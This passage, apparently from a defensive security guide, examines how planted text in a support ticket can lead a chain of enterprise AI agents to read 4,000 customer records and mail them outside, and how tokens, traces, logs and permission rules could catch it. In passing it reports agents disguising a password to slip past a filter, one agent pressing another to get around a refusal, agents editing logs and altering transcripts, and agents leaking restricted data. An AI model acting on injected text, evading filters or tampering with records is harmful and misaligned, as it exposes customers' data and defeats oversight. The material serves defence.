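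*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) argues that SIEM and UEBA act late because they correlate events that have already happened, whereas an attacker who manipulates an agent has to put the plan into words first. Dana's ticket contained the whole plan, including the outside address, before any agent opened it. Inspecting what agents read could therefore give an earlier warning than logging what they do. Logs would still be needed, because some agents exceed their scope without any planted text, as in Irregular's research system.

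Sometimes the log entries are missing altogether, and better detection rules cannot help. Datadog Security Labs found that changes to certain settings of agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio did not produce the log events that Microsoft had documented. Datadog sells monitoring, but anyone with a test account can check a finding like this. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes a related flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reportedly let users read and summarise files without an entry in the audit log. Zack Korman, the researcher who disclosed it, says that Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 and chose not to notify customers. The Australian Signals Directorate also says that tools may act outside the part of the system that the organisation monitors.

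### DLP: known patterns and known exits

DLP assumes that sensitive material has a recognisable form and leaves through an exit where software can inspect it. The chief marketing officer of Mimecast, a security company, writes in TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that DLP "was built around a human moving a file". The mail gateway in Dana's company logged this:

`10:42:40 from=report-agent to=external attachments=0 patterns_matched=0 result=delivered`

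Whether a typical rule fires depends on how the report agent words its summary. A rule that counts names and account numbers would probably flag a table of 4,000 of them, but a few paragraphs about which customers owe the most, and how much, would pass. This can happen without any intent to hide data, because summarising involves rewording. Agents can also disguise data deliberately, as Irregular's two agents did with a password until the filter let it through.

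Pattern matching still works well for secrets with a fixed format. Uber uses a filter that checks prompts for the typical form and randomness of passwords and keys before they go to a coding agent. Li and colleagues report that 206 of the 212 credentials it flagged were real, a precision of 97.2%, but they don't report how many it missed. They also say that simple checks like this fail when the detector has to understand what a tool does or what the company's policies allow. Recognising an overdue balance in a sentence requires that kind of understanding.

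Data may also leave by a route that the mail gateway does not cover. If an outside provider runs the company's language model, the customer records left the company when the help agent's model read them, before the report agent wrote its email. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, treat the connection to the model provider as the main route for data to leave research computing clusters, because it is encrypted, permitted and always busy. Dana's company presumably has a contract that covers the transfer to the provider, but an attacker who can make an agent pass data through that connection still avoids every DLP rule on outgoing mail.

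A well-chosen rule can also fail because of a fault in the product. In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot Chat was using confidential emails that a DLP policy should have kept from it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that the cause was a coding error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A company that tested its policy only on the inbox would have missed the fault.

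The easiest change for Dana's company is to check the recipient instead of the content. A rule that holds any agent's email to an address the company has never written to would have stopped the summary and let the Friday list through. It would not stop an attacker who receives the data somewhere familiar, as AppOmni's did in the ticket itself. Data labels, which a later section covers, are meant to survive the rewording.

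### UEBA: an ordinary day for the account

UEBA assumes that an account's past behaviour shows what is normal for it. The records agent reads between 1,000 and 1,500 customer records on most days and about 5,500 on Fridays. On the Tuesday of the leak, the UEBA tool noted:

`account=records-agent rows_today=5200 range_30d=1000-5500 risk=low`

A tool that compares the day with the whole month finds nothing unusual. One that compares Tuesdays with Tuesdays would raise an alert, but the alert would name only the records agent, and an analyst might well assume finance had run the list early. It would be better to keep a separate baseline for each kind of requester. If no support clerk's request had ever led the agent to fetch more than 40 records, a request for 4,000 would be at least 100 times the previous maximum, whatever the day. Again, the log must include the requester's name.

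Many behaviour rules also assume that accounts are used at human pace. A rule that flags an account for opening 100 customer records within a minute would catch a clerk who is copying the database. But the records agent opens that many whenever ten clerks ask it for help at once. After a week of false alarms, the security team is likely to raise the agent's threshold or exempt its account, which leaves the rule effective only against clerks.

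UEBA vendors are nevertheless optimistic. In *Exabeam*, a 2025 Computer Weekly interview, the company's chief AI officer, Steve Wilson, argues that companies should treat agents as potential insider threats and watch their behaviour over time. He doubts that filters for suspicious prompts can keep up, since attackers can write in other languages or hide instructions in emojis, images and audio. Exabeam sells UEBA, so he has a reason to prefer this approach, but his argument about prompts is sound. He also acknowledges that Exabeam was still working with AI developers to get suitable logs of what agents do. This limits UEBA because a baseline of normal behaviour can only be as good as the logs used to build it.

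### How often the tools catch such events

No one seems to have independently tested commercial IAM, EDR, SIEM, DLP or UEBA products against agents that exceed their scope. No survey or collection of incidents seems to show how many such events these tools caught. Most claims about how much these tools miss come from companies that sell products to fill the gap.

*Attestation is All You Need* comes closest to a comparison. Li and colleagues, at Texas Tech University and NVIDIA, simulated four attacks on agents in a research computing cluster. In the first three, the agent reads text planted in a shared data file, a temporary folder on a shared machine, or the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, one agent leaves sensitive data in a shared folder and another picks it up and sends it out. The researchers replayed recordings of the attacks through simplified versions of conventional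 defences and through AEGIS, their own system.

| Defence | Attacks caught, out of four |
|---|---|
| Network DLP | 2 |
| File access auditing | 2 |
| Strict sandboxing (isolating the agent) | 2 |
| Behaviour analytics for each agent | 0 |
| AEGIS | 4 |

AEGIS checks each agent's actions against a list of what its task allows. It also raises an alert when one agent writes to a place that another soon reads from. With this second check turned off, AEGIS missed the attack that used two agents. Dana's case has the same structure, since the read and the email are suspicious only when considered together.

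The numbers deserve much less weight than this idea, because the researchers designed the attacks, the conventional defences and the winning system, and tested only four attacks. Behaviour analytics detected none of them. The researchers say this is because each agent in the coordinated attack looks plausible alone, but that applies to only one of the four, so their version of the analytics may have been weak. A commercial product with months of real data could do better or worse.

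A much larger data set exists for ordinary intrusions. Picus Security, which sells attack simulation, analysed more than 338 million simulated attacks that its customers ran against their own live systems in the first half of 2026. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the customers' defences blocked 69% of the attacks overall but only 37% of the actions that came after the attacker had logged in. *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that they blocked 79% of privilege escalation attempts, about one in 10 attempts at quiet searching and collecting, and 7% of attempts to move data out.

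None of these simulated attackers was an AI agent, and Picus's customers may not be typical, but the pattern is still relevant. Conventional tools do fairly well against privilege escalation in the older sense, where an attacker gains rights that an account did not have. They do poorly against someone who logs in with valid credentials, quietly gathers data and sends it out, which is all that Dana's chain of agents did.

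Tools built for agents can also miss the abuse of permissions. In the Uber team's own benchmark, their detector caught all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations but only one of five that abused permissions. Five attacks are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but a company shouldn't assume that a newer product will catch this kind of abuse.

### Whether the gap lies in detection or in response

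Some security professionals think companies already have most of what they need. The Mimecast executive argues in TechRadar that an agent with an employee's access is a faster version of the familiar insider risk, and that three established practices still apply, namely comparing behaviour with a baseline, reviewing access, and offboarding (withdrawing access when somebody leaves). Daniel Card, a consultant at Xservus, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that agents are "basically just computer programs" and that companies can observe, detect and block whatever a program does. The Australian Signals Directorate, which has no commercial interest in the matter, also advises organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks.

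There is good evidence that offboarding helps. Palo Alto Networks investigated an attack in which intruders used valid tokens from a sales tool to get into a company's Salesforce customer database, and the activity looked like routine automation. Afterwards the breached company found nearly 100 other outside services connected to Salesforce, many of them dormant, unmonitored or registered to former employees. Keeping an inventory and following an offboarding checklist would have removed many of these connections. AI agents' credentials can also stay active after they are no longer needed.

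The two camps disagree less than they appear to, though. The same TechRadar article says that the practices carry over but tools such as DLP do not. It adds that access controls do not show what an agent does within its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise asks for DLP tuned to agents and a single log of all exchanges between them.

Sources disagree more sharply about what happens once the logs exist. Korman, who now heads the AI security firm Embroidery, says in ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs" and still did not catch its agents' break-ins, which a later section examines. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which draws on more than 750 incidents, says that in many of them "the signals were there", but investigators had to piece them together from disconnected sources. Both companies benefit from this diagnosis, since one sells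 security for AI and the other products that bring logs together. The Picus figures also support it, as customers' systems logged 58% of the simulated attacks but raised alerts for only 14%, so roughly three-quarters of the logged attacks triggered no alert. Rules that performed badly accounted for 49% of the failures Underhill reports, and missing logs for 41%.

Human reviewers at Uber found that 34% of the alerts were true, another 17% were true but harmless, mostly caused by the company's own security testers, and 49% were false. Alerts about exposed credentials soon became too numerous for people to review, and many of the credentials had already left the company by then. Uber responded with the filter that blocks credentials before they leave.

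Dana's company has to fix its recording first. One way to test this is to give an analyst all the logs from that Tuesday and ask what happened. The analyst would find the read of 4,000 records and the mail 28 seconds later, and could guess that they belong together. But without a record of the messages between the agents, the analyst could not show that the request came from Dana's ticket or rule out an early run of the finance list. If the logs did answer these questions, the fault would lie with the rules or with the people who receive the alerts. The speed of the leak limits what either can achieve. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in its 2025 investigations. Here, even an alert at 10:42:41 would have come one second too late to stop the mail, so only a check that runs before the action can prevent a leak this fast.

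| Tool | What it sees in Dana's case | What it misses | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | A permitted read by the records agent's account | Dana and the ticket behind the request | A token that names Dana and the agent, with a check against her permissions |
| EDR | A familiar process with its usual connections | Prompts, and messages between agents | Process records joined with the agents' own session records |
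| SIEM | Up to five separate, valid events | The link between them, and anything no system logged | One task number in every log, and regular tests that expected events arrive |
| DLP | An outgoing mail with no known pattern | Reworded data, and data sent to the model provider | A hold on agents' mail to new recipients, and labels that stay with the data |
| UEBA | A total within the account's monthly range | A request far outside what support clerks ask for | A baseline for each kind of requester |

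## Recording who asked which agent to do what

To be able to trace a leak back to Dana's ticket, the company has to change how its agents identify themselves and what its systems write down. The order matters, because each step relies on the one before:

1. List every agent with its owner, its credentials and the agents it may exchange requests with.
2. Give each agent an identity of its own.
3. Carry the original requester's name through every handoff.
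4. Record each message, tool call, permission change and data access under one trace number.
5. Store the records where agents cannot write.

### The inventory and separate identities

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies call the list a trusted registry. They recommend comparing it regularly with the agents that are actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. For Dana's company, the list might start like this:

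| Agent | Owner | Credentials | Takes requests from | Sends requests to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help agent | Head of support | Token of the person asking, own account | Support and finance staff | Records agent, report agent |
| Records agent | Customer data team | Service account that reads all 40,000 records | Help agent | Nobody |
| Report agent | Finance team | Service account that sends mail outside | Help agent | Nobody |

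Even this short list shows the weakness before any data leaks. The help agent reads text from strangers, and it can reach both an agent with access to the whole customer database and an agent that sends mail outside the organisation. A reviewer who checks the accounts one at a time could easily miss this combination.

As well as accounts, the credentials column should cover API keys, SSH keys (used to log in to servers), access granted through other services and sessions that are already logged in. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the agencies behind the joint guidance, counts all four as part of the damage an agent could do, in interim advice published in August 2026. The NCSC also asks for a named person responsible for each agent's operation, and for credentials that expire quickly.

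Sub-agents are harder to list because they don't exist until a task needs them. A company can register the parent agent that creates them and have its software give each sub-agent a temporary identity that includes the parent's name. The joint guidance would let agents delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded grant chain, which shows who gave which access to whom. With this record, an investigator can see that a sub-agent held a permission at 10:42 even if the permission had expired by 10:45.

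For the second step, the guidance recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and that both sides of every connection prove their identity. This does little for agents that share a process, as Dana's do, because all the keys are in the same memory and one misled agent could use another's. The company would have to run the three agents separately, which would also send their messages through a point where it can record them.

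### How a token names everyone in the chain

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets one program act for a person in another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth to cover handoffs. It lets a program give a login service one token and receive another that suits the next system. The request can include both a subject token, which identifies the person the work is for, and an actor token, which identifies the program that does the work.

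If Dana's company used this method, her request would reach the customer database in four steps:

1. Dana signs in, and the help agent receives her token.
2. The help agent sends the login service Dana's token as the subject and its own as the actor. It gets back a token for the records agent that contains both names.
3. The records agent receives this token along with the request. To query the database, it sends the token to the login service as the subject and adds its own as the actor.
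4. The login service issues a third token, which is valid for the database and contains the whole chain.

Without its technical fields, such as the expiry time, the third token would look like this:

```
{
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "help-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The "aud" (audience) field names the system that should accept the token, and the first "sub" field names the subject. The outer "act" field names the current actor, and the "act" field nested inside it names the previous one. The token therefore shows that the records agent is acting for the help agent, which is acting for Dana. Login services normally sign their tokens, so an agent cannot remove a name without invalidating the signature.

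The database can now check the query against Dana's 10 records. Jones and colleagues allow such a decision to depend only on the subject and the current actor. They call earlier actors "informational only", and those names are kept for logs and investigations. Under the standard, the database may therefore refuse the query because of Dana's permissions, but not merely because the help agent passed it on.

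Two further features help limit misuse. Dana's token can list the agents that may act for her, in a field called "may_act", and the login service can refuse any other agent. Each new token can also have a narrower scope and a shorter life than the last. The example token in the specification expires after one minute. However, cancelling Dana's original token does not automatically cancel the tokens that agents have already obtained with it.

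### Where products lose the chain

A product can support token exchange and still lose most of these names, because much of the standard is optional. What the database is able to log depends on what happened at the handoff:

| Handoff to the database | Names the database can log |
|---|---|
| The records agent uses its own service account | Records agent |
| The records agent exchanges Dana's token without adding an actor token | Dana |
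| The login service includes only the current actor | Dana, records agent |
| The login service also includes earlier actors | Dana, records agent, help agent |

The first row describes Dana's company on the day of the leak. The second describes impersonation, which is an easy mistake to make because the exchange works without the optional actor token. Even when an agent supplies one, the login service decides whether to issue a token with both names. The chain can also be lost at an MCP server, which may log in to the database under its own account.

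Longer chains also lack common rules. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but does not specify how systems should extend, preserve or check them over several exchanges. Developers have to invent their own conventions, so two products may both follow the standard but be unable to interpret each other's chains. There is no agreed rule, for example, on whether an agent that exchanges a token twice should appear twice. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a similar gap between different kinds of token, which matters when agents work across organisations.

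Prasad and colleagues propose that the login service create an identifier at the start of a task and keep it through every exchange. In the stricter versions, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, so that an auditor doesn't have to rely on the login service alone. A company could also hide parts of the chain from some recipients, such as an outside supplier. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document, and this version expires on December 17, 2026. It may still change, so a buyer can't yet expect products to follow it.

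A buyer can test a product by sending a harmless request through two or three agents and reading the log of the last system. If the log omits the user or any of the agents, the product or its configuration isn't preserving the full chain of requests. The test takes an afternoon and is more informative than a data sheet that says the product supports RFC 8693.

Even a complete and correctly signed chain doesn't establish who wanted the action. It would list Dana as the requester of all 4,000 records, although a stranger wrote that instruction and she never saw it. Prasad and colleagues also caution that disclosing the chain does not prevent abuse through a message's content. An investigator who relied on the names alone might blame Dana, so the company also needs a record of what its agents read.

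### One trace number for every event

Software engineers already trace requests through many systems, mainly to find faults and delays. The first system gives the request a trace number, and each system passes that number on with the request. Every step, called a span, is logged with the trace number, its own number and the number of the step that started it. An analyst can use these three numbers to reconstruct the request as a tree of steps.

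OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common formats for such records, including a set of field names for generative AI. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers calls to agents, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools. For someone investigating a leak, the fields that are off by default matter most:

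| What an investigator needs | Field | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent, and which version | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Yes, if available |
| Which conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Yes, if available |
| Which tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Yes |
| What the agent asked the tool for | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | No |
| What the tool returned | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
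| What the model read and wrote | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | No |
| Who made the original request | None | No |

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the records agent's entry for Tuesday would contain the time and the name of its lookup tool, but not the "overdue" filter or the 4,000 rows. It would look the same as an entry for a clerk's single lookup. The designers had good reasons to leave out content, which can be large and sensitive, but the default record is nearly useless for detecting privilege escalation or unusual data movement.

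OpenTelemetry's full list of fields, *Gen AI*, has none for the person behind a request or for the delegation chain. Dana's company would have to add both and fill them from the token. The trace shows the order of events, but the company shouldn't treat the trace number as proof of anything, because the number is unsigned and any program can attach any number to a request. It needs the signed token to establish who took part.

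The conventions are also still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they have the status "Development". According to Wang, the repository had no official release as of August 21. Wang works for TrueFoundry, which sells software that exports these records, but readers can easily check the status, and OpenTelemetry's own list marks every field as moved. In May, the database vendor Greptime (2026) found no public timetable for a stable version.

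This affects detection because rules refer to fields by name. In one revision that Greptime lists, `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system`. OpenTelemetry also tells older software to keep the old names unless somebody switches it to the new ones, so two agents in the same company can use different names for the same field. A rule written for one name will silently miss records that use the other. The company should settle on one version and convert older records to it as they arrive.

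Engineers often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to find a slow server. If the company kept one trace in a hundred, it would have a 99% chance of keeping no trace of Dana's case. Security records need to include every trace, at least for tasks that read sensitive data or send anything outside the company.

A trace can also break when a product doesn't pass the trace number on. The next system then starts a new trace, and the two halves look unrelated. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry has conventions for passing the number through MCP, but that products don't necessarily follow them. The trace also breaks when text planted in an agent's memory during one task takes effect in another. One remedy is to store each memory with the trace number of the task that created it.

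One agent can influence another without sending it a message. In Rehberger's demonstration, GitHub Copilot influenced Claude Code by changing a settings file, so no call connected them. The fourth step therefore includes permission changes, which should cover changes to the files that determine what an agent may do without approval, as well as changes to accounts and roles.

### The log of the leak, before and after

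Dana's three agents ran in one program on the Tuesday of the leak, so the two requests that passed between them left no usable entry. The analyst had three lines from three systems:

| Time | System | Account | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42:03 | Ticket system | Dana | Read ticket 5512 |
| 10:42:12 | Customer database | Records agent | Read 4,000 rows, filter "overdue" |
| 10:42:40 | Mail gateway | Report agent | Delivered a mail to an outside address |

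Suppose the company had made all the changes, but the database only logged Dana's name and did not yet check her permissions. The same event would then leave six entries, each with the trace number 7f3a and Dana's name as the requester:

| Step | Started by | Time | Acting party | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 10:42:01 | Dana | Asked the help agent to go through her open tickets and suggest replies |
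| 2 | 1 | 10:42:03 | Help agent | Read ticket 5512, written by an outside sender |
| 3 | 1 | 10:42:09 | Help agent | Asked the records agent for every overdue customer |
| 4 | 3 | 10:42:12 | Records agent, for the help agent | Read 4,000 customer records |
| 5 | 1 | 10:42:30 | Help agent | Sent the records and an outside address to the report agent |
| 6 | 5 | 10:42:40 | Report agent, for the help agent | Mailed a summary to that address |

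The analyst can now rule out an early run of the Friday list, because a finance employee would have requested it. The request in step 1 also doesn't explain the read in step 4, since answering Dana's tickets doesn't require data on every overdue customer. The next section gives rules for detecting such mismatches.

The table still doesn't prove that the ticket caused the leak. Steps 2 and 3 both belong to the help agent's work on step 1, and the trace does not record why the model chose step 3. The analyst would have to find the planted instructions in the stored text of ticket 5512. That text must be a copy made when the agent read the ticket, because an attack may overwrite the original, as in AppOmni's ServiceNow demonstration.

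If the database did check Dana's permissions, step 4 would record a refusal instead.

### Keeping the records out of the agents' reach

An agent that can edit logs, like the patching agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, can remove evidence. The OpenAI incident, which a later section covers, also involved altered transcripts.

The joint guidance recommends running agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete log entries. In practice, the software around the agent sends each entry to a separate collector, which can add entries but not change them. The agent's account has no rights on the machine that stores the entries.

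This protects entries that already exist, but a compromised agent could still send false ones or none. The guidance therefore calls for several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with other systems' logs. Dana's company could check each read in the customer database for a matching step in a trace. A read without a matching step means an agent acted outside the recorded chain or the recording failed, and either is worth an alert. A step without a matching read may mean the agent reported work it never did. The comparison is useful only if the database writes its log independently of the agent.

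The guidance recommends that organisations keep unified logs of all exchanges between agents, record tool use and its results in a form that people can read, log changes to identities and privileges, and monitor agents' internal processes, including their reasoning. These measures are sensible, but the guidance presents them as a long list without priorities and offers no log format, retention period or evidence on how well any of them works.

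A log of agents' actions may end where an agent hands over to a tool that the organisation doesn't monitor. When several agents share a decision, such as approving a payment, fragmented logs can make it impossible to establish which one caused an error. Investigators often can't repeat the event to find out, since the same prompt can lead to different actions the second time. Agents also produce long chains of reasoning and a lot of repetitive text, much of it useless for oversight, and they can work faster than people can follow. Following the advice to monitor everything, including the reasoning, makes this volume and speed harder to manage.

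### What the records cost

Suppose an organisation's agents carry out 50,000 tasks a day, with 30 events in each, which makes 1.5 million events. If each event's log entry records names, numbers, the tool, the row count and the recipient, it takes about 2 KB, and the log grows by about 3 GB a day. With the full text that the agents read and wrote, an entry might take 40 KB, which would add up to about 60 GB a day.

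| Kept for | 2 KB per event | 40 KB per event |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 3 GB | 60 GB |
| 30 days | 90 GB | 1.8 TB |
| One year | 1.1 TB | 22 TB |

The short entries are cheap enough to keep for a year. Full text is affordable for a shorter time, though storing it in a SIEM product is expensive because these products often charge by volume. An organisation that kept short entries for a year and full text for 30 days would store about 3 TB instead of 22 TB. Thirty days is a compromise, since it is about twice the median of 14 days that intruders went undetected in Mandiant's investigations, but half of them went undetected for longer than the median.

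Much of the full text is repetition, because a model receives the whole conversation again at every call and a simple logger stores it each time. If a task takes ten calls and each adds 4 KB, the logger stores 4 KB, then 8 KB, and so on up to 40 KB, or 220 KB altogether. Storing each piece once and referring to it afterwards would take 40 KB. The joint guidance calls for storage-efficient logging without explaining how to do it, and removing this repetition is probably the easiest place to start.

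### Full text, privacy and secrets

Privacy is a bigger objection to keeping full text than storage. In Dana's case, a full record of step 4 would include the details of 4,000 customers, so the company would hold a second copy of the data it had just leaked, in a system that many engineers may be able to search. The records would also contain everything Dana typed to the help agent, so the company would need rules about who may read that and for what purpose.

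Passwords and keys are a more immediate danger. A log of everything that Irregular's backup server agent read would contain the administrator's password that the agent found, and anyone with access to the log could use that password. A log that collects such secrets from every agent in the company would be one of the most valuable things an intruder could find.

On the other hand, a company that keeps no text can't find out why an agent acted. A record of only names and tools would leave out the instructions planted in ticket 5512 and the messages in which Irregular's Lead agent pressed the Analyst to get around a refusal. It would show that the agents did something odd, but not whether an attacker, another agent or a badly written instruction was responsible.

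OpenTelemetry lets a company leave content unrecorded (the default), record it in the trace, or store it separately and put only a reference in the trace. It recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, because the company can then restrict access to the content without restricting access to the traces. The project has not yet documented a common way to write the references, so each company must choose its own.

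Separate storage suits Dana's company, but it doesn't have to store everything. It could treat the material according to its use in an investigation:

- **Text from outside and messages between agents.** Keep these in full for 30 days, since they are where planted instructions and pressure from other agents appear.
- **Results from the customer database.** Keep the query, the row count and the customer numbers, but not the customers' details. At 7 bytes each, 4,000 customer numbers take 28 KB, and they tell the company exactly whom it has to notify after a leak.
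- **Passwords and keys.** Replace them with a marker before the entry reaches the store. A filter like Uber's can recognise the common formats.

The filter will miss some secrets, so the company still has to treat the content store as sensitive. It should let few people open the store, log each time they do, and change any password found there. It should also be careful about letting an AI assistant search the store, because the planted instructions from ticket 5512 are still there, word for word, and an assistant that reads them could follow them as the help agent did.

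## Detecting privilege escalation along a chain of agents

A company can look for possible escalation before any agent runs. The inventory of agents lists who may send requests to each one and which credentials it holds. A security team can use it to work out what access a clerk, or a stranger who files a support ticket, could gain through a chain of agents.

### Searching the permissions for paths

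Administrators of Windows networks have searched permissions this way for years. They treat accounts, groups and computers as points, draw an arrow wherever one gives control over another, and look for routes from an ordinary account to a domain administrator. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes this analysis as standard practice in enterprise security and credits tools such as BloodHound with making it widely accessible.

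With agents, an arrow has to cover influence as well as control, because a stranger's text can steer an agent on which the stranger has no account. The search takes four steps:

1. Draw a point for each group of people, agent, tool, credential and data store, including outsiders whose text an agent reads.
2. Draw an arrow from one point to another if the first can use the second, make it act or send it text.
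3. Mark the starting points that have few privileges and the actions that would do serious harm.
4. List every route from a starting point to a harmful action.

At Dana's company, the search finds four routes:

```
outside sender -> ticket -> help agent -> records agent -> read 40,000 customers
outside sender -> ticket -> help agent -> report agent  -> mail any address
support clerk  -> help agent -> records agent -> read 40,000 customers
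support clerk  -> help agent -> report agent  -> mail any address
```

Each arrow exists for a good reason. All four routes pass through the help agent, so the two arrows that leave it are the best places for a control. If the report agent accepted only requests that finance staff started, both mail routes would disappear and the Friday list would still go out. The routes to the customer records would remain, because support staff need to look up customers.

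In July 2026, SpecterOps extended the commercial version of its BloodHound software to cover agents in Microsoft's products (*Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, 2026). SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* gives the example of a low-privileged employee who can reach sensitive cloud resources by calling an agent, because the agent runs on the credentials of the person who built it. In such a case, several individually valid settings, often owned by different teams, combine to create an attack path.

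Researchers have built similar tools. *ATAG* (2025) starts from a vulnerable agent, usually one that deals with the outside world, lists the routes an attacker could take and ranks them by risk. *AgentFlow* (2026) derives the graph from the agents' code. It includes every link the code permits, even those that never occur in practice, so some of its warnings are false. *FAVA* (2026) passes a permission graph to a solver, a program that checks logical constraints. The solver determines whether data with a certain label can reach a forbidden exit, but its guarantee covers only the graph it receives.

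Missing arrows are therefore the main weakness of the approach. Rehberger's route from GitHub Copilot to Claude Code appears only if somebody has drawn an arrow for "can write to a file that the other agent loads". The password in Irregular's maintenance script would appear only if the search covered the contents of files. An unknown flaw in a program, like the one in Irregular's wiki, would not appear. A route shows only that an escalation is possible, so the company still needs checks while the agents work.

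### What a chain of agents may do

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) breaks the confused deputy problem into conditions that a detector can check. Permission tables show whether the user lacks a privilege that the deputy has, but only a record of who asked whom can show that the deputy used it because of the user's request.

The usual remedy is the intersection rule, under which a chain may do only what everyone in it may do. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, state it as a requirement for preventing escalation between agents. If E(x) is the set of x's entitlements, then for Dana's request:

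```
allowed = E(Dana) ∩ E(help agent) ∩ E(records agent)
```

Dana is allowed to read 10 customer records, while the records agent is allowed to read 40,000. At least 3,990 of the 4,000 leaked records were therefore outside Dana's permissions.

But if applied literally, the rule would also forbid access to those 10 records, because the help agent's own account cannot read any customer record. The company has to define what each agent may request on behalf of others separately from what it may do for itself. The help agent could, for example, be allowed to "read customer records for the person named in the token". The intersection then contains Dana's 10 records.

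Leaving the agents in the middle out of the calculation would miss the access to the confidential ticket in AppOmni's ServiceNow demonstration, although it is simpler and the token exchange standard permits it. The administrator and the second agent could both read every ticket, and only the first agent had a narrow job. If the first agent's limit had been "read the ticket in question and set its category", the full intersection would have excluded the confidential ticket.

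A company can apply the rule before each action and block those that break it, or apply it to the logs afterwards and raise alerts. Dana's entitlements depend on her open tickets, so an overnight check has to use the tickets that were open at 10:42:12. Otherwise it will flag legitimate reads for every ticket she closed that afternoon. Permissions can change during a long task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that such a change interrupt the agents at once, since a check at the start of the task would miss it. Some agents run on a schedule, with no person at the start of the chain. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires every step's authority to lead back to a grant by a human, so for a scheduled task the company could use the entitlements of whoever approved it.

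Agents can also fail to pass on a task's restrictions. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a planted request for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

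Veski and colleagues address this with macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add a restriction but from which nobody can remove one. The login service signs the first entry with a secret key, and each later signature depends on the one before. Dana's token might look like this:

```
sig0 = HMAC(secret, "request=7f3a")
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "data=customers with Dana's open tickets")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "operation=read")
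```

HMAC is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An agent that receives only sig2 can add a fourth restriction, but it cannot recover sig1 and remove the read-only restriction. In the researchers' tests, adding a restriction was 30 times faster than obtaining a narrower token from the login service. The method depends on the agents' code passing the token on correctly. It would not help if the records agent ignored the token and used its own service account.

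### Whether agents apply the rule unprompted

A well-designed agent might ask who wants data before sharing it. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this with simulated office workflows. An employee sends an assistant a harmless planning question without requesting private data. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent for HR, finance or security, which can open a colleague's full record. The specialist can also ask who the employee is and what they may see.

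Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs, and no specialist asked about the employee's permissions. In the 30 HR runs, salaries never leaked, but performance ratings leaked in 21. The models may treat pay as private but ratings as useful background for planning. The ten models ranged from one leak in nine runs to nine in nine.

Ma and colleagues deliberately made the workflow weak by giving the specialist instructions that favoured complete answers and described the assistant as a trusted colleague, so 78% is not an estimate of how often leaks happen in a real company. Their test of a repair is more informative, because when the workflow passed on the employee's permissions with the request, there were no leaks in 20 runs and the employee still got an answer every time. However, they tried the repair on only one model, and their test of usefulness was lenient, since an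 answer only had to contain an expected keyword.

### A legitimate request that the rule blocks

Suppose Omar, Dana's colleague in dispatch, needs to know whether a customer's account is overdue before he releases an order. He is not allowed to read the account, which shows what the customer owes and why. The records agent could properly tell him "yes" or "no", but the intersection rule blocks the request because he isn't entitled to read accounts.

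The company could exempt dispatch staff from the rule whenever they use the records agent, but Omar could then obtain any customer's full account. A narrower solution is to make the question a permission of its own:

```
permission:  ask-overdue
holders:     dispatch staff
input:       one customer number, from an order the person is handling
output:      yes or no
limit:       30 questions per person per day
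owner:       customer data team
expires:     31 March 2027
```

The intersection rule now works without an exemption, because Omar holds "ask-overdue", the help agent may pass such questions on, and the records agent may answer them. Ordinary program code should produce the answer, because a language model might add the amount, much as the specialists in Ma and colleagues' test gave out performance ratings without being asked. The daily limit matters because someone could otherwise rebuild the list of overdue accounts by asking about each of the 40,000 customers. At 30 questions a day, that would take 1,334 days.

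An overly broad exception would repeat the mistake made with Hardy's compiler, which had a licence for a whole directory but needed only one file.

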